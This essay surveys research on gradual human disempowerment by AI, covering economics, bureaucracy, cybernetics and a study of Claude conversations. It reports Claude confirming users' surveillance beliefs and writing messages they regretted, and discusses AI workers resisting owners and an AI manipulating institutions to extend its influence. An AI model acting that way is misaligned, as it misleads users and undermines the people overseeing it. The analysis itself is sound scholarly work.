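Wages rise by two thirds, so workers can buy more. But their share of total income falls from 60 percent to 10, and so does their share of tax revenue. If wages had disappeared at the start, the government would have lost 60 percent of its revenue. Afterwards it would lose 10 percent, which a fast-growing economy might make up within a year or two.

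Kulveit and colleagues use the term "relative disempowerment" for a situation in which people keep or even increase their wealth but have less and less say in what the economy produces. Economic growth would be high, which might hide the change, particularly if much of the growth consisted of data centres serving other data centres.

In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose housing, food and energy cost workers 40 at the start, and AI companies then bid up the price of land and electricity until the same goods cost 120. Workers who earn 100 could no longer afford them, even if average prices had not risen and entertainment were almost free. Wages themselves could also fall. In an economy of 1,000, workers would earn less than their original 60 once labour's share dropped below 6 percent. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations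 by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages grow at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so a period of rising wages would not prove that the danger had passed.

The example leaves out that people would still have votes and might own capital, either of which could protect them. If the workers in the table owned half the capital, their income would rise from 80 to 550 and their share would fall only from 80 percent to 55. Widely shared ownership would therefore prevent much of the relative loss, as long as owners could keep what they had. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they could, and cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who held most of the wealth when the industrial revolution began but still lost power to entrepreneurs. The aristocrats lost that power over generations, though, and many stayed rich.

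The same distinction applies outside the economy. Kulveit and colleagues compare relative cultural disempowerment to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them. In politics, relative disempowerment might bring less crime and better public services, but protests would no longer change anything. Under absolute disempowerment, the state would treat its citizens as a nuisance or a threat.

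### Evidence from conversations with Claude

Nearly all of this is about the future, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in how people use AI now. For *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

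The researchers defined a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. People's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment by looking for conversations in which Claude confirmed a doubtful belief, passed moral judgement for the user, or made personal decisions for them. One AI model filtered out largely irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable model rated the rest on a four-step scale from none to severe.

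| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% (about 1 in 1,300) |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% (about 1 in 2,100) |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% (about 1 in 5,600) |
| Severe vulnerability, such as a personal crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
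| The same, in conversations about software | Under 1% |

In the worst cases, Claude told some users they were right to believe they were under surveillance, and some of them ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Other users sent a partner or relative a message Claude had written, then immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". If the same rate applied, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

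These rates are rough. The rating model came within one step of human raters more than 95 percent of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-step scale, because rating a moderate case as severe still counts as agreement. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and could not detect regret that users felt later. They also had no comparison with human advice, so the study cannot show whether Claude confirms false beliefs more often than friends, horoscopes or websites do.

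Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users rated thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025. Some of the increase may reflect changes in who submitted ratings or how willing people were to confide in Claude. Users rated conversations with this potential higher than average, but gave lower ratings when they had clearly acted against their own values. A company that trained its AI mainly to please users in the short run could therefore encourage dependence unintentionally. However, in an experiment with 360 artificial prompts, Anthropic's standard model of human preferences did little to encourage responses with disempowerment potential and did not discourage them.

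The study gives some support to one part of the theory, that people may hand over decisions voluntarily and like the result. It provides very little evidence about whether institutions still need people. A nurse who asks Claude every evening what to write to her boyfriend may still be indispensable at the hospital, while a programmer with excellent judgement may lose his job to AI. Sharma and colleagues accept that gradual disempowerment could happen with or without much situational disempowerment. They suggest the two could be linked through teams of people and AI, which may outcompete people working alone before AI can replace people altogether. If such teams routinely produced work that did not reflect their members' values, the economy could drift away from those values while everyone still had a job. To test that, researchers would have to follow organisations over time and record who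 makes their decisions, because transcripts from a single week cannot show such a change.

### Why owners of obedient AI might lose control

Kulveit and colleagues claim that humanity as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system does what its owner wants. Workers could lose influence because the owners would no longer need them, but that alone would leave the owners, who are also human, in charge. So Kulveit and colleagues also have to explain why the owners would lose influence.

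They answer that competition forces owners to delegate to AI. A company whose managers check every decision will be slower than one that lets its AI decide, and may lose its customers. As the AI's work becomes faster and more complicated, the managers also become less able to judge it. Each system might follow its instructions correctly while the economy as a whole moved away from what anyone wanted. The owners would keep their shares but would not understand or direct what their companies did.

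Christiano raised a difficulty with this kind of reasoning when Critch published the production web story. He argued that an obedient company would also automate and would trade as efficiently as its rivals, but it would still pay its shareholders at the end. If food became scarce, an obedient AI would work as hard to secure food for people as others worked to build factories. It could also tell its board of directors what was going wrong. Critch replied that the board would already have told the AI to stop consulting it, because the meetings slowed the company down. Every board might want all the companies to slow down, but none could do so alone without falling behind its rivals, and competition law might forbid them to agree on it.

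They also disagreed about how much looking after human interests would reduce a company's efficiency. Christiano thought the loss would be very small, while Critch thought it could be large in the early years, when companies were competing for position. If one group of companies keeps people in charge of major decisions and grows by 9 percent a year, while an equally large group does not and grows by 10 percent, the first group still has 45 percent of the market after twenty years. If the rates are 10 and 30 percent, it has about 3 percent. With the smaller gap, its share would take more than 350 years to fall that far, which leaves plenty of time to change the rules. The argument therefore holds only if oversight slows growth substantially, and nobody has yet measured how much it does so in an economy run largely by AI.

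The economist Tyler Cowen responded to the paper by asking when humans were ever in control. He also expected AI to have many owners who would check one another, and saw no reason to think that AI systems across the world would collude against people. Mowshowitz, who quotes Cowen at length, replies that the argument does not require collusion. Nobody has ever controlled the whole economy, but people's choices have shaped it, and systems that failed them badly enough tended to break down. Having many owners might even make the problem worse, since each would face more competitors and have more reason to let its AI act on its own.

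Mowshowitz is right about collusion, but his reply does not fully answer Cowen's point about ownership. An owner who lets AI make the daily decisions has lost control the way an airline passenger has. To lose authority, the owner must also become unable to take the decisions back. Lock-in could cause this if nobody remembered how to run the company, or if switching off its AI would bankrupt it. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, Christiano imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers and later regretting it. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI workers would be powerful enough to stop them from taking it back. But the second obstacle is partly a takeover, since AI workers who resist their owners are no longer obedient. If the AI remains obedient, the only obstacle is the difficulty of working without it.

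A high cost would still decide the outcome if each owner had to bear it alone. The account therefore depends on strong competition and weak coordination. It is most convincing for rival armies and companies in fast-moving markets, and less so for a hospital or a regulated monopoly that can keep people in charge without losing its customers. In 1886, an association removed the penalty for going first by coordinating American railway companies to change their gauge together. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar joint measures for AI, including mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI systems owning property, and taxes on AI revenue to subsidise human work. They expect most such limits to be temporary, because the more wealth people give up under a rule, the more they gain by evading it, and countries that refuse to join could become the richest and most powerful.

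Zwetsloot and Dafoe are more hopeful. They cite the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, even though many of them were rivals. It helped that a few large companies made most of the chemicals and could develop substitutes. An agreement to keep people in charge of companies and armies would have to cover far more organisations, and inspectors would have to distinguish managers who make decisions themselves from those who sign whatever the AI recommends.

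## AI compared with markets and bureaucracies

Some social scientists think large AI models are best understood as working like markets and bureaucracies. In their view, all three make a complicated society manageable by simplifying it, and who gains power depends partly on what the simplification leaves out. For example, a manager who signs whatever an AI recommends is relying on a summary of a situation he has not examined himself, as managers did long before AI with accounts, forecasts and subordinates' reports.

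### Why organisations simplify

Herbert Simon spent much of his career studying how people make decisions in a world too complex for one person to take in. People compare only a few options, forget things and have limited time for each decision. They therefore usually "satisfice", Simon's word for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. A factory's buyer, for example, rings steel suppliers until one makes an acceptable offer, rather than studying every mill in the country.

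Simon thought institutions make up for some of these limits. As *Understanding AI as a social technology* recounts, he described both markets and hierarchies as ways of dividing up decisions. In a market, someone buying steel needs to know its price and properties, but not how the mill works. In a hierarchy, people leave some decisions to others. Under the definition in Simon's 1946 article *The Proverbs of Administration*, a subordinate accepts authority whenever he lets another person's decision guide his behaviour, whatever he thinks of its merits. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes at length a limit Simon later added, that employees obey only within an "area of acceptance". A typist, for example, may type any letter her employer dictates but refuse to forge a signature.

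The sociologist James Beniger (1986) used similar ideas to explain the industrial revolution in *The Control Revolution*. He argued that steam power made American production and transport too fast and complex for people to manage. Trains crashed, and railways lost track of freight cars for months at a time. After a fatal head-on collision in Massachusetts in 1841, the Western Railroad gave its staff fixed responsibilities and lines of reporting, creating one of the first formal management structures in American business. Shalizi notes in a review of the book that Beniger counted product standards, bureaucracy and even advertising as information technology. Industry needed better control to work at all, and better control then allowed it to grow further.

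These innovations worked partly by getting rid of information. Beniger defined rationalisation as "the destruction or ignoring of information in order to facilitate its processing". A printed form does this because the clerk who fills it in ignores everything that doesn't have a box. Beniger and Nass (1984) called such work "preprocessing" and found from census data that the share of American workers doing it had risen steadily.

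In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the anthropologist James Scott examined how simplification by officials affects people and places. States introduced permanent surnames, land registers and censuses to make their populations "legible", meaning easy for an official to identify, count and tax. In Scott's best-known example, foresters in eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony wanted to predict revenue from timber, so they recorded only the wood they could sell. Their successors remade the forests to match these records, planting a single species in straight rows. The first crop grew well, but later ones did much worse because the planners had cleared away the undergrowth and the mixture of species that kept the soil fertile.

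### Coarse-graining and the Chicago grain trade

A coarse-graining is a summary of a complex reality that keeps some features and discards the rest. The term comes from physics, where the temperature of a gas summarises the motion of its molecules. Prices, census categories and exam grades are also coarse-grainings. Macaques use them when a weaker animal signals submission to a stronger one, which lets the troop keep track of who would probably win a fight without remembering every past encounter.

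*AI as Social Technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026) takes its main example of the politics of coarse-graining from William Cronon's history of Chicago. Before the railways, a farmer's wheat travelled in sacks, and buyers inspected each lot. Chicago's steam-powered grain elevators, which were huge warehouses, stored wheat from many farms in common bins, so merchants needed categories that let them treat one bushel as equal to another. In the 1850s the Chicago Board of Trade introduced standard grades. Buyers in distant cities could then order a grade of wheat without seeing it, which benefited honest buyers and sellers.

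But the grades were crude, and the elevator owners learned to profit from this. Suppose inspectors could score wheat out of 100. Wheat scoring at least 90 is Grade 1 and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while wheat scoring 80 to 89 is Grade 2 and sells for 90 cents. One farmer delivers a bushel that scores 98, and another delivers two bushels that score 86. The elevator owner pays them $2.80 in total and mixes the wheat. The mixture scores exactly 90, so all three bushels are now Grade 1 and sell for $3.00. The owner has made 20 cents without improving any wheat.

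The profit comes entirely from information that the grades discard. If the price rose by one cent per point, the farmers would receive $1.08 for the first bushel and 96 cents for each of the others, a total of $3.00, and mixing would earn nothing. But inspectors would then have to measure every load precisely, which the grades were meant to avoid. The farmers couldn't easily mix the grain themselves either, because each had only his own crop, while the elevator owner had everybody's.

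Farmers felt cheated, but they struggled to organise against a system that looked purely technical. Illinois eventually helped them by putting grain inspection under a public commission in 1871, and in 1877 the Supreme Court upheld the state's power to regulate what elevators charged. Simplification had given the elevator owners an advantage, which they kept only while they also influenced the rules.

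### Large models as a social technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) places AI models in this tradition. A large language model is a statistical summary of a huge body of human writing. Like a price or a figure for national output, the summary is "lossy", so nobody can recover all the original detail from it. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot to help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters contributed to the model, and with the workers who rated its answers.

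Useful summaries can cause trouble by leaving out important information. Before 2008, central banks followed a few main variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where the financial crisis was developing. Market prices often leave out the damage from carbon emissions until a government taxes them. Developers train language models to perform well on average, so the models tend to be most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare ones, including those of small groups of people. They can also give a wrong answer without any sign that the case is unusual.

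An important difference between an AI model and a price or a grade of wheat is that a user can ask the model further questions. An official who doubts a model's summary of a thousand complaints, for example, can ask for the complaints that don't fit it, though she may not get all of them.

Farrell and colleagues go further and call it "fundamentally misconceived" to see large models as intelligent agents. They argued that more data and computing power would not turn such models into agents, though they accepted that some other kind of AI might one day become one. This is the weakest part of their case, because companies now use systems built around language models to carry out long tasks with little supervision. But the comparison with older institutions can still hold, since bureaucracies carry out tasks as well as summarise information.

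### How orders get lost in a hierarchy

If large models can do some of the work of a bureaucracy, they may change who controls it. Many who expect AI to strengthen the top of a hierarchy start from the fact that leaders' orders are often not carried out as intended. The economist Oliver Williamson modelled this in 1967. Suppose every manager in an organisation directs ten people. An order then passes through six hand-overs to reach a million workers (10^6). If each hand-over preserves 90 percent of what the leader intended, about 53 percent (0.9^6) reaches the workers.

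Reports also lose content on the way up. Sending a problem to the top and an answer back down takes twelve hand-overs, and about 28 percent of the content survives.

AI could help by passing on orders more accurately or by letting each manager direct more people, which would remove some levels of the hierarchy.

| | 90% preserved at each hand-over | 99% preserved at each hand-over |
|---|---|---|
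| Each manager directs 10 people (six hand-overs) | 53% | 94% |
| Each manager directs 100 people (three hand-overs) | 73% | 97% |

Williamson's model does not assume disobedience. According to van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, he drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which each person copied the previous person's version of a story or picture. After eighteen people had redrawn it, an owl had become a recognisable cat. Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, added self-interest. He argued that officials tell their superiors what suits them and interpret orders to their own benefit, so leaders need extra channels that bypass the middle levels. According to Brookings' *Thickening Government*, the American government had four layers of senior appointees under President Kennedy in 1960 and three times as many by 1992.

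How much control is lost at each level seems to depend on what is being controlled, so the assumption of a constant loss does not fit the evidence very well. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy*, a study of 215 departments, distinguished control over results from control over how people behave at work. Control over results passed through three levels with fairly little loss. Control over behaviour showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because it depended on local conditions. Leaders may therefore already be able to impose targets on the lowest levels, but not ways of working. AI would add most to their power where they want to control how people work as well.

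### The case that AI strengthens the top

*Where We Are Headed* (Ball, 2025) compares how managers and AI agents would respond to a chief executive who wants to change how a company works. Managers may misunderstand the order, ignore it or carry it out in a way designed to make it fail, whereas perhaps millions of AI agents would readily obey. Dean Ball, who soon afterwards became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, connects this to the "unitary executive", the theory that the president has complete authority over the executive branch. AI might give the president that authority in practice. Ball expects organisations to become more efficient, but also more variable, because more would depend on the people at the top.

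Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) make a more detailed case about government in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They start from Simon's account of human limits, which they suggest AGI could largely remove. An agency might become one large system that copies itself, works on many cases at once and shares what each copy learns. Or it could keep its offices and ranks but fill them with AI agents, which would be faster, more consistent and less emotional than human officials.

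Some of the benefits would go to citizens. For example, the IRS audits many low-income families who claim a particular tax credit, partly because their returns are simple enough for a crude program to check. These audits have fallen heavily on Black single mothers. A more capable system could consider each family's circumstances and also examine the complicated returns of the rich.

Bullock and colleagues are more worried about liberty. They borrow from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson the idea that free societies occupy a "narrow corridor". On one side is a state too strong for its citizens to restrain, and on the other is a state too weak to protect them. AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A government could have AI watch every camera and enforce every law, including laws that people now break harmlessly. In 2022, for instance, Tesla recalled driving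 software that rolled slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers do this all the time, and the police usually let them. If AI also replaced officials and there were no deliberate arrangements for sharing control, a very small number of people could end up making the decisions. (Automated security forces would make them less dependent on others still.)

The same technology could weaken the state if private groups adopted it first. They might use AI to build financial structures that no inspector could follow, create false identities, or overwhelm officials with the activity of billions of agents. So even Bullock and colleagues do not claim that AI must favour those at the top of the hierarchy.

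They also describe practical obstacles. In one trial, a fraud-detection system correctly identified fake companies, but the tax department acted on the warnings slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for handling them. Courts cannot punish an AI as they can a corrupt official. If many agencies use the same model, they can all make the same mistake at once.

Part of their case is true by definition. If AGI means a system that does officials' tasks at least as well as skilled officials do, it could take over those tasks. The definition doesn't settle whether a government's work consists entirely of such tasks, which is where Farrell and Shalizi disagree with them most strongly.

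### What officials do besides obeying

Farrell and Shalizi object to the picture of a bureaucracy as a machine for carrying out instructions. Officials also have to choose between goals that share no common measure. In the 1930s, the Work Projects Administration was supposed both to revive the American economy and to give the unemployed immediate help. Suppose it had to choose among three plans for the winter:

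| Plan | People employed | Bridges built |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 10 |
| B | 60,000 | 30 |
| C | 50,000 | 25 |

Calculation can eliminate plan C, which is worse than B on both counts, but choosing between A and B requires somebody to decide how many jobs a bridge is worth. Plan A is better if a bridge is worth fewer than 2,000 jobs, and B is better if it is worth more. As the computer scientist Benjamin Recht puts it, "you can't optimize a trade-off". Choices like this come up at every level of an agency, often because the law that created the agency set conflicting goals.

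Officials also coordinate without waiting for orders. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in 1965 that central coordination might be only a small part of all coordination. For example, an engineer who learns that a school will open next to a new road can phone the school's planners and agree on a crossing without involving the minister.

Armies have learned the value of leaving such decisions to the people on the spot. According to The American Interest's *Mission Orders and Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2013), overcentralised command was a serious problem for the United States in Vietnam, where President Johnson reportedly chose individual bombing targets. In 1986 the US Army revised its field manual to emphasise "mission orders", in which senior commanders set the aim and leave as much of the execution as possible to their subordinates. Being able to reach every soldier directly may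 therefore make a leader less effective.

Finally, officials notice things nobody told them to look for. A strange case can lead a caseworker to rethink what the policy means, whereas an algorithm may confidently misapply its existing categories. The political scientist Daniel Berliner found a similar weakness in automated analysis of public comments. The analysis groups common opinions well but is poor at spotting the single letter that describes a problem nobody had considered, and finding such letters is much of the reason for consulting the public.

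Farrell and Shalizi accept that AI will help with some kinds of coordination. American military services use different words for the same things, so the Department of Defense has an official programme to standardise terminology. Language models are very good at translating between such jargons. A model could also combine papers from a field office in Nebraska with statistics from Florida and national data from Washington, which no official has time to do. This would give a government much more knowledge of its own affairs and its citizens. But the official reading the result would still see a summary of summaries, and rival departments would fight over what went into it.

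### Distorted statistics in China

Chinese leaders have long had trouble finding out what their subordinates are doing. They have judged provincial officials partly by economic growth, so officials have learned to inflate the figures. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then the Communist Party's leader in Liaoning province, told the American ambassador that he preferred to look at electricity consumption, rail freight and bank lending. These were harder to fake, but officials have a reason to distort any measure their superiors reward.

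Farrell and Shalizi expect subordinates to keep trying to mislead their leaders, and leaders to keep trying to detect it, if leaders use language models to assess them. An official whose career depends on the model's report can have his staff write documents designed to improve his assessment. The model may still detect more lies than a human inspector would, and Farrell and Shalizi do not claim to know whether leaders or subordinates would gain.

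Their other case is the famine under Mao. Around 1959, provinces reported exaggerated harvests, and the central authorities took grain based on those reports. More than 30 million people starved, according to the figure Farrell and Shalizi cite. Suppose a province grows 100 tonnes of grain, reports 150, and has to hand over 30 percent of what it reports. It gives up 45 tonnes and keeps 55, instead of the 70 it would have kept after an honest report. If its people need 60 tonnes, the false report causes a famine.

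In this case, local officials carried out the leaders' orders to collect grain all too effectively, but accurate information about the harvest did not reach the leaders. Perfect obedience would have made matters worse unless the leaders also received better information. AI might have provided it, for example by estimating harvests from satellite images. But leaders also have to be willing to hear bad news. In 1959, Mao dismissed his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, for criticising the policy. A ruler who controls an AI's training can make it avoid unwelcome subjects from the start. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, already avoids direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre.

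Repression also deprives AI of data. Farrell and Shalizi cite research by Yang, who argues that authoritarian states suppress the open dissent from which a model could learn to predict unrest. A government may therefore watch everyone and still fail to predict a revolt, because its records come from years when people hid what they thought.

Farrell and Shalizi make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using language models will be "less amenable to control than critics fear and proponents hope". One reason is that nobody can tell exactly what a model discards when it summarises information, so nobody can properly correct for it. People harmed by the system may also struggle to explain how it harms them, as the Midwestern farmers did, which may make political conflict over AI stranger. The bet would come true in almost any outcome between complete control and none, so it is more useful as a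 reason to doubt both extremes than as a forecast.

### Which objections depend on today's models

Some of Farrell and Shalizi's objections are about the language models of early 2026. They cite research by Alexander Hägele and colleagues which found that models become more erratic the longer they reason, and they doubt that larger models will solve this. They also say that statistical models handle genuinely new situations badly.

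Events since then have weakened these objections. In May 2026 The Decoder reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about distances between points. The model could not have copied the answer from its training data, because nobody had found it before. METR reported in November that publicly available models could succeed half the time at tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Models can therefore produce original results and complete long tasks.

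This does not make AI systems good at handling every kind of surprise. A mathematician knows which conjecture she is trying to settle and can check a proof, whereas a caseworker has to notice when a file that looks routine is not, and may never learn that she missed something. But how well AI does this could change from one year to the next, so it is not a permanent reason to keep human officials.

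The opacity behind the "hesitant bet" could also decrease. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside models, and if they succeed, leaders will be better able to correct a model's blind spots or deliberately create the ones they want.

Mutual adjustment is not a lasting obstacle either. Many copies of an AI could consult one another about the road and the school as human planners do, only faster. That would make the bureaucracy more efficient without giving the minister more control over it, since she would know no more about their agreements than she did about the phone call. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, raises the same concern about war. If both sides used AI systems built for speed, the systems could react to each other faster than any commander could follow, and escalate a conflict that a human commander might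 have slowed down.

Ball's account of instant obedience also assumes that AI agents will do what they are told. Bullock and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about how to make advanced AI pursue the goals people intend, and that in an extreme case an AI might manipulate government institutions to extend its own influence. Engineers may yet solve this problem, so leaders might eventually be able to rely on AI agents.

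### Limits that capability does not remove

Two of the objections would apply to any system, however capable. The simpler one is that summaries leave things out. A scheme with four grades can distinguish at most four kinds of wheat, whoever does the grading, and a one-page report on a province has to omit nearly everything about it. A better AI would choose more wisely what to omit and could answer questions about the rest, so the damage might become small. But as long as a person at the top has to read the report, it will omit something, and whoever decides what to omit will have some influence over the reader.

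The other objection is about goals. No amount of intelligence can discover how many winter jobs a bridge is worth if the answer depends on what people value and they disagree. An AI could predict the effects of each plan, ask citizens what they prefer and point out inconsistencies in their answers. Somebody would still have to decide whose preferences count and how much, and if people leave that decision to the AI, they give it authority as well as work.

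Farrell and Shalizi are right that this keeps government political, but it does not guarantee that power stays spread out. When human officials handle thousands of conflicts between goals, each makes a small share of the decisions. A president with obedient AI agents could set one rule, such as counting a bridge as worth 2,000 jobs, and have every office apply it. The choice would be just as political as before, but far fewer people would take part in it. The main restraint would be the president's limited time, because rules never cover every case and the AI would have to guess at the cases the president did not settle.

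AI's effect on hierarchy depends heavily on what a government wants it to do. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, Farrell distinguishes two groups of reformers whose plans can sound alike. DOGE, the programme of US government cuts that Elon Musk led in 2025, treated officials as people who should carry out the leader's wishes. Other reformers want to free officials from excessive rules so that they can respond to what the public needs. A benefits office could use the same AI model for either purpose. The model could apply the minister's rules to every claim, so that any change she makes affects every decision the next day. Or it could gather the facts for a caseworker, who can make an exception and tell the minister why the rule needs changing.

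## Intelligence as a product of social organisation

If markets and bureaucracies already make groups of people more capable than their members, the next great increase in intelligence might also come from better organisation. James Evans, who helped to write the 2025 paper comparing large models with older institutions, makes this argument with two colleagues from a Google research team in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026). They expect billions of people and an even larger number of AI agents to become more intelligent together, "like a city", and reject the idea of a single mind that improves itself until it far surpasses humanity.

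### From primate groups to bureaucracies

Evans and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean any period when minds began working together in a new kind of unit. Their history starts with primates, whose intelligence, they hold, grew with the size of their social groups rather than the difficulty of their habitats. Biologists dispute this, and some find that diet predicts brain size better than group size does. Language then allowed people to build on what earlier generations knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy moved part of this shared intelligence into institutions that outlasted their staff. The Sumerian system of grain accounts was in a sense more intelligent than the scribe who kept them, because he could do his job without understanding what the accounts did for the economy.

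Language models come next in the sequence because developers train them on the written record of all this cooperation. An AI agent can also split a hard problem among copies of itself and combine the results.

The history shows that organisation can raise intelligence enormously, but it is weaker evidence that organisation will matter most for AI, because our ancestors had few other options. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) distinguish genetic, cultural and cooperative improvement. Human genes change slowly, so recent gains came from culture and the division of labour. But engineers, or AI systems themselves, can quickly rewrite an AI's code and design, so improvements to the individual system could matter much more than they did for people. Genewein and colleagues treat large collectives as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside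 more computing power, new kinds of AI and self-improvement, and they expect that several could operate at once.

### Metasystem transitions and the global brain

The physicist Valentin Turchin had proposed a similar history in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). His central concept was the metasystem transition, which Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Metasystem Transition* defines as similar systems joining into a larger one with an additional mechanism for controlling them. The standard example is the evolution of multicellular organisms. At first the cells just stuck together. Later they specialised, and some became a nervous system that controlled the rest.

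Turchin's sequence begins with the control of movement, continues through reflexes, learning and human thought, and ends with culture, which controls thought. He also applied the concept to machines. A mechanical calculator carries out arithmetic, and a computer adds a program that controls the arithmetic. In this case, a single machine gains a new level of control without being joined to others.

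Unlike Evans and colleagues, Turchin made control part of the definition, which matters for who holds power. In another standard example, a state forms an army from conscripts, and thousands of people who used to run their own lives come under one command. The army is more capable than the conscripts were separately, and far fewer people decide what it does.

The Belgian cyberneticist Francis Heylighen was more optimistic. In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), he described world society as a living system with transport and industry as its metabolism and the computer network as its nervous system, or "global brain". He knew that comparing people to cells reminded readers of Hitler and Stalin, but he predicted more freedom and a decline of hierarchies. He pointed out that biologists no longer think organisms depend on a central planner, and that markets already coordinate people without one.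 He also thought people were more like the cells of a sponge, which can survive alone, than like ants. *Selection at the Social Level* (1995), which he wrote with Donald Campbell, considers the internalised restraint, laws and markets that hold people together despite their conflicting interests.

In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, a historical review, Heylighen wrote that no individual, organisation or machine controls the network. That may well be true of the internet as a whole, but power does not require control of everything on it. A company that owns the data centres can raise its prices or cut off a customer, even if it could never predict what the network will do.

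### The law of requisite variety

Cyberneticists also tried to measure how much a controller can achieve. The best-known result comes from *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby (1956). Ashby imagined a game in which a disturbance determines the row of a table, and a controller sees the row and then chooses a column. The entry where they meet is the outcome. If no column contains the same outcome twice, the controller can keep the outcome the same only by changing its response whenever the disturbance changes. With nine rows and three columns, the controller therefore cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below three (9/3).

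The rule is simpler in bits, because each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities and division becomes subtraction:

variety of outcomes ≥ variety of disturbances − variety of responses

Ten bits of disturbance represent 1,024 possible disturbances, and six bits of response represent 64 possible responses. At least 1,024/64 = 16 different outcomes therefore remain, so the controller leaves at least 10 − 6 = 4 bits uncorrected. Having more responses available can lower this minimum, but choosing better among the existing 64 cannot.

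The surroundings may also absorb some disturbances before the controller has to act, as a tortoise's shell does. If they absorb 3 bits in this example, the minimum falls from 4 bits to 1. A controller therefore does not always need as much variety as the disturbances it faces, as Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* points out. A bacterium survives in a complicated environment with only two responses, moving randomly faster or moving randomly slower.

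A controller also has to receive information and send out instructions. Ashby set his readers an exercise about a general who faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can vary its movements by a million bits a day. Ten signallers each send him 60 letters a minute for eight hours, at two bits a letter. That comes to 576,000 bits a day, under 6 percent of the enemy's 10 million. If he dictates orders at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours, he sends out only 360,000. Even with perfect judgement, he cannot receive or send enough information to match all the enemy's movements.

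Ashby concluded from the law of requisite variety that Hitler's control over Germany, which people called total, amounted to "1 man-power". This is right about what Hitler could have corrected by himself. But Ashby also showed that a controller with a perfectly reliable regulator under him can control the outcome completely, because he only has to choose the target. A dictator's officials and police add their responses to his own to the extent that they obey him, and a million obedient AI agents would add far more. The law therefore explains why a complex society needs many people or machines to run it, but it allows all of them to serve a single master.

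### The debate inside a reasoning model

Evans and colleagues rely heavily on an experiment about what happens inside a single AI. Reasoning models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer, and Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, looked for signs of conversation in these steps. (Evans and Agüera y Arcas were among the authors, so the experiment and the essay are not independent.)

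The researchers gave 8,262 problems in subjects such as science, mathematics and logic to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to several models without this training. They used another AI model to look for four conversational behaviours in the answers. The table compares each reasoning model with a conventional model built from the same base. The figures are percentage-point differences in the share of answers that contained each behaviour, for the same problems and adjusted for length.

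| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking and answering its own questions | +35 | +46 |
| Shifting perspective | +21 | +38 |
| Conflict between perspectives | No significant rise reported | +29 |
| Reconciling perspectives | +19 | +34 |

On one chemistry problem, for example, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included an objection to its own assumption about a molecule, while its conventional counterpart produced no self-questioning and gave a wrong answer. The judging model identified five characters in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, including a sceptic who checked the others' assumptions.

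Kim and colleagues tested whether conversation causes better answers by altering a smaller model while it worked. They used a tool that separates the model's internal activity into thousands of features, and chose one that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". The model then played Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening the feature raised accuracy on 1,024 puzzles from 27.1 to 54.8 percent, while pushing it the other way lowered accuracy to 23.8 percent.

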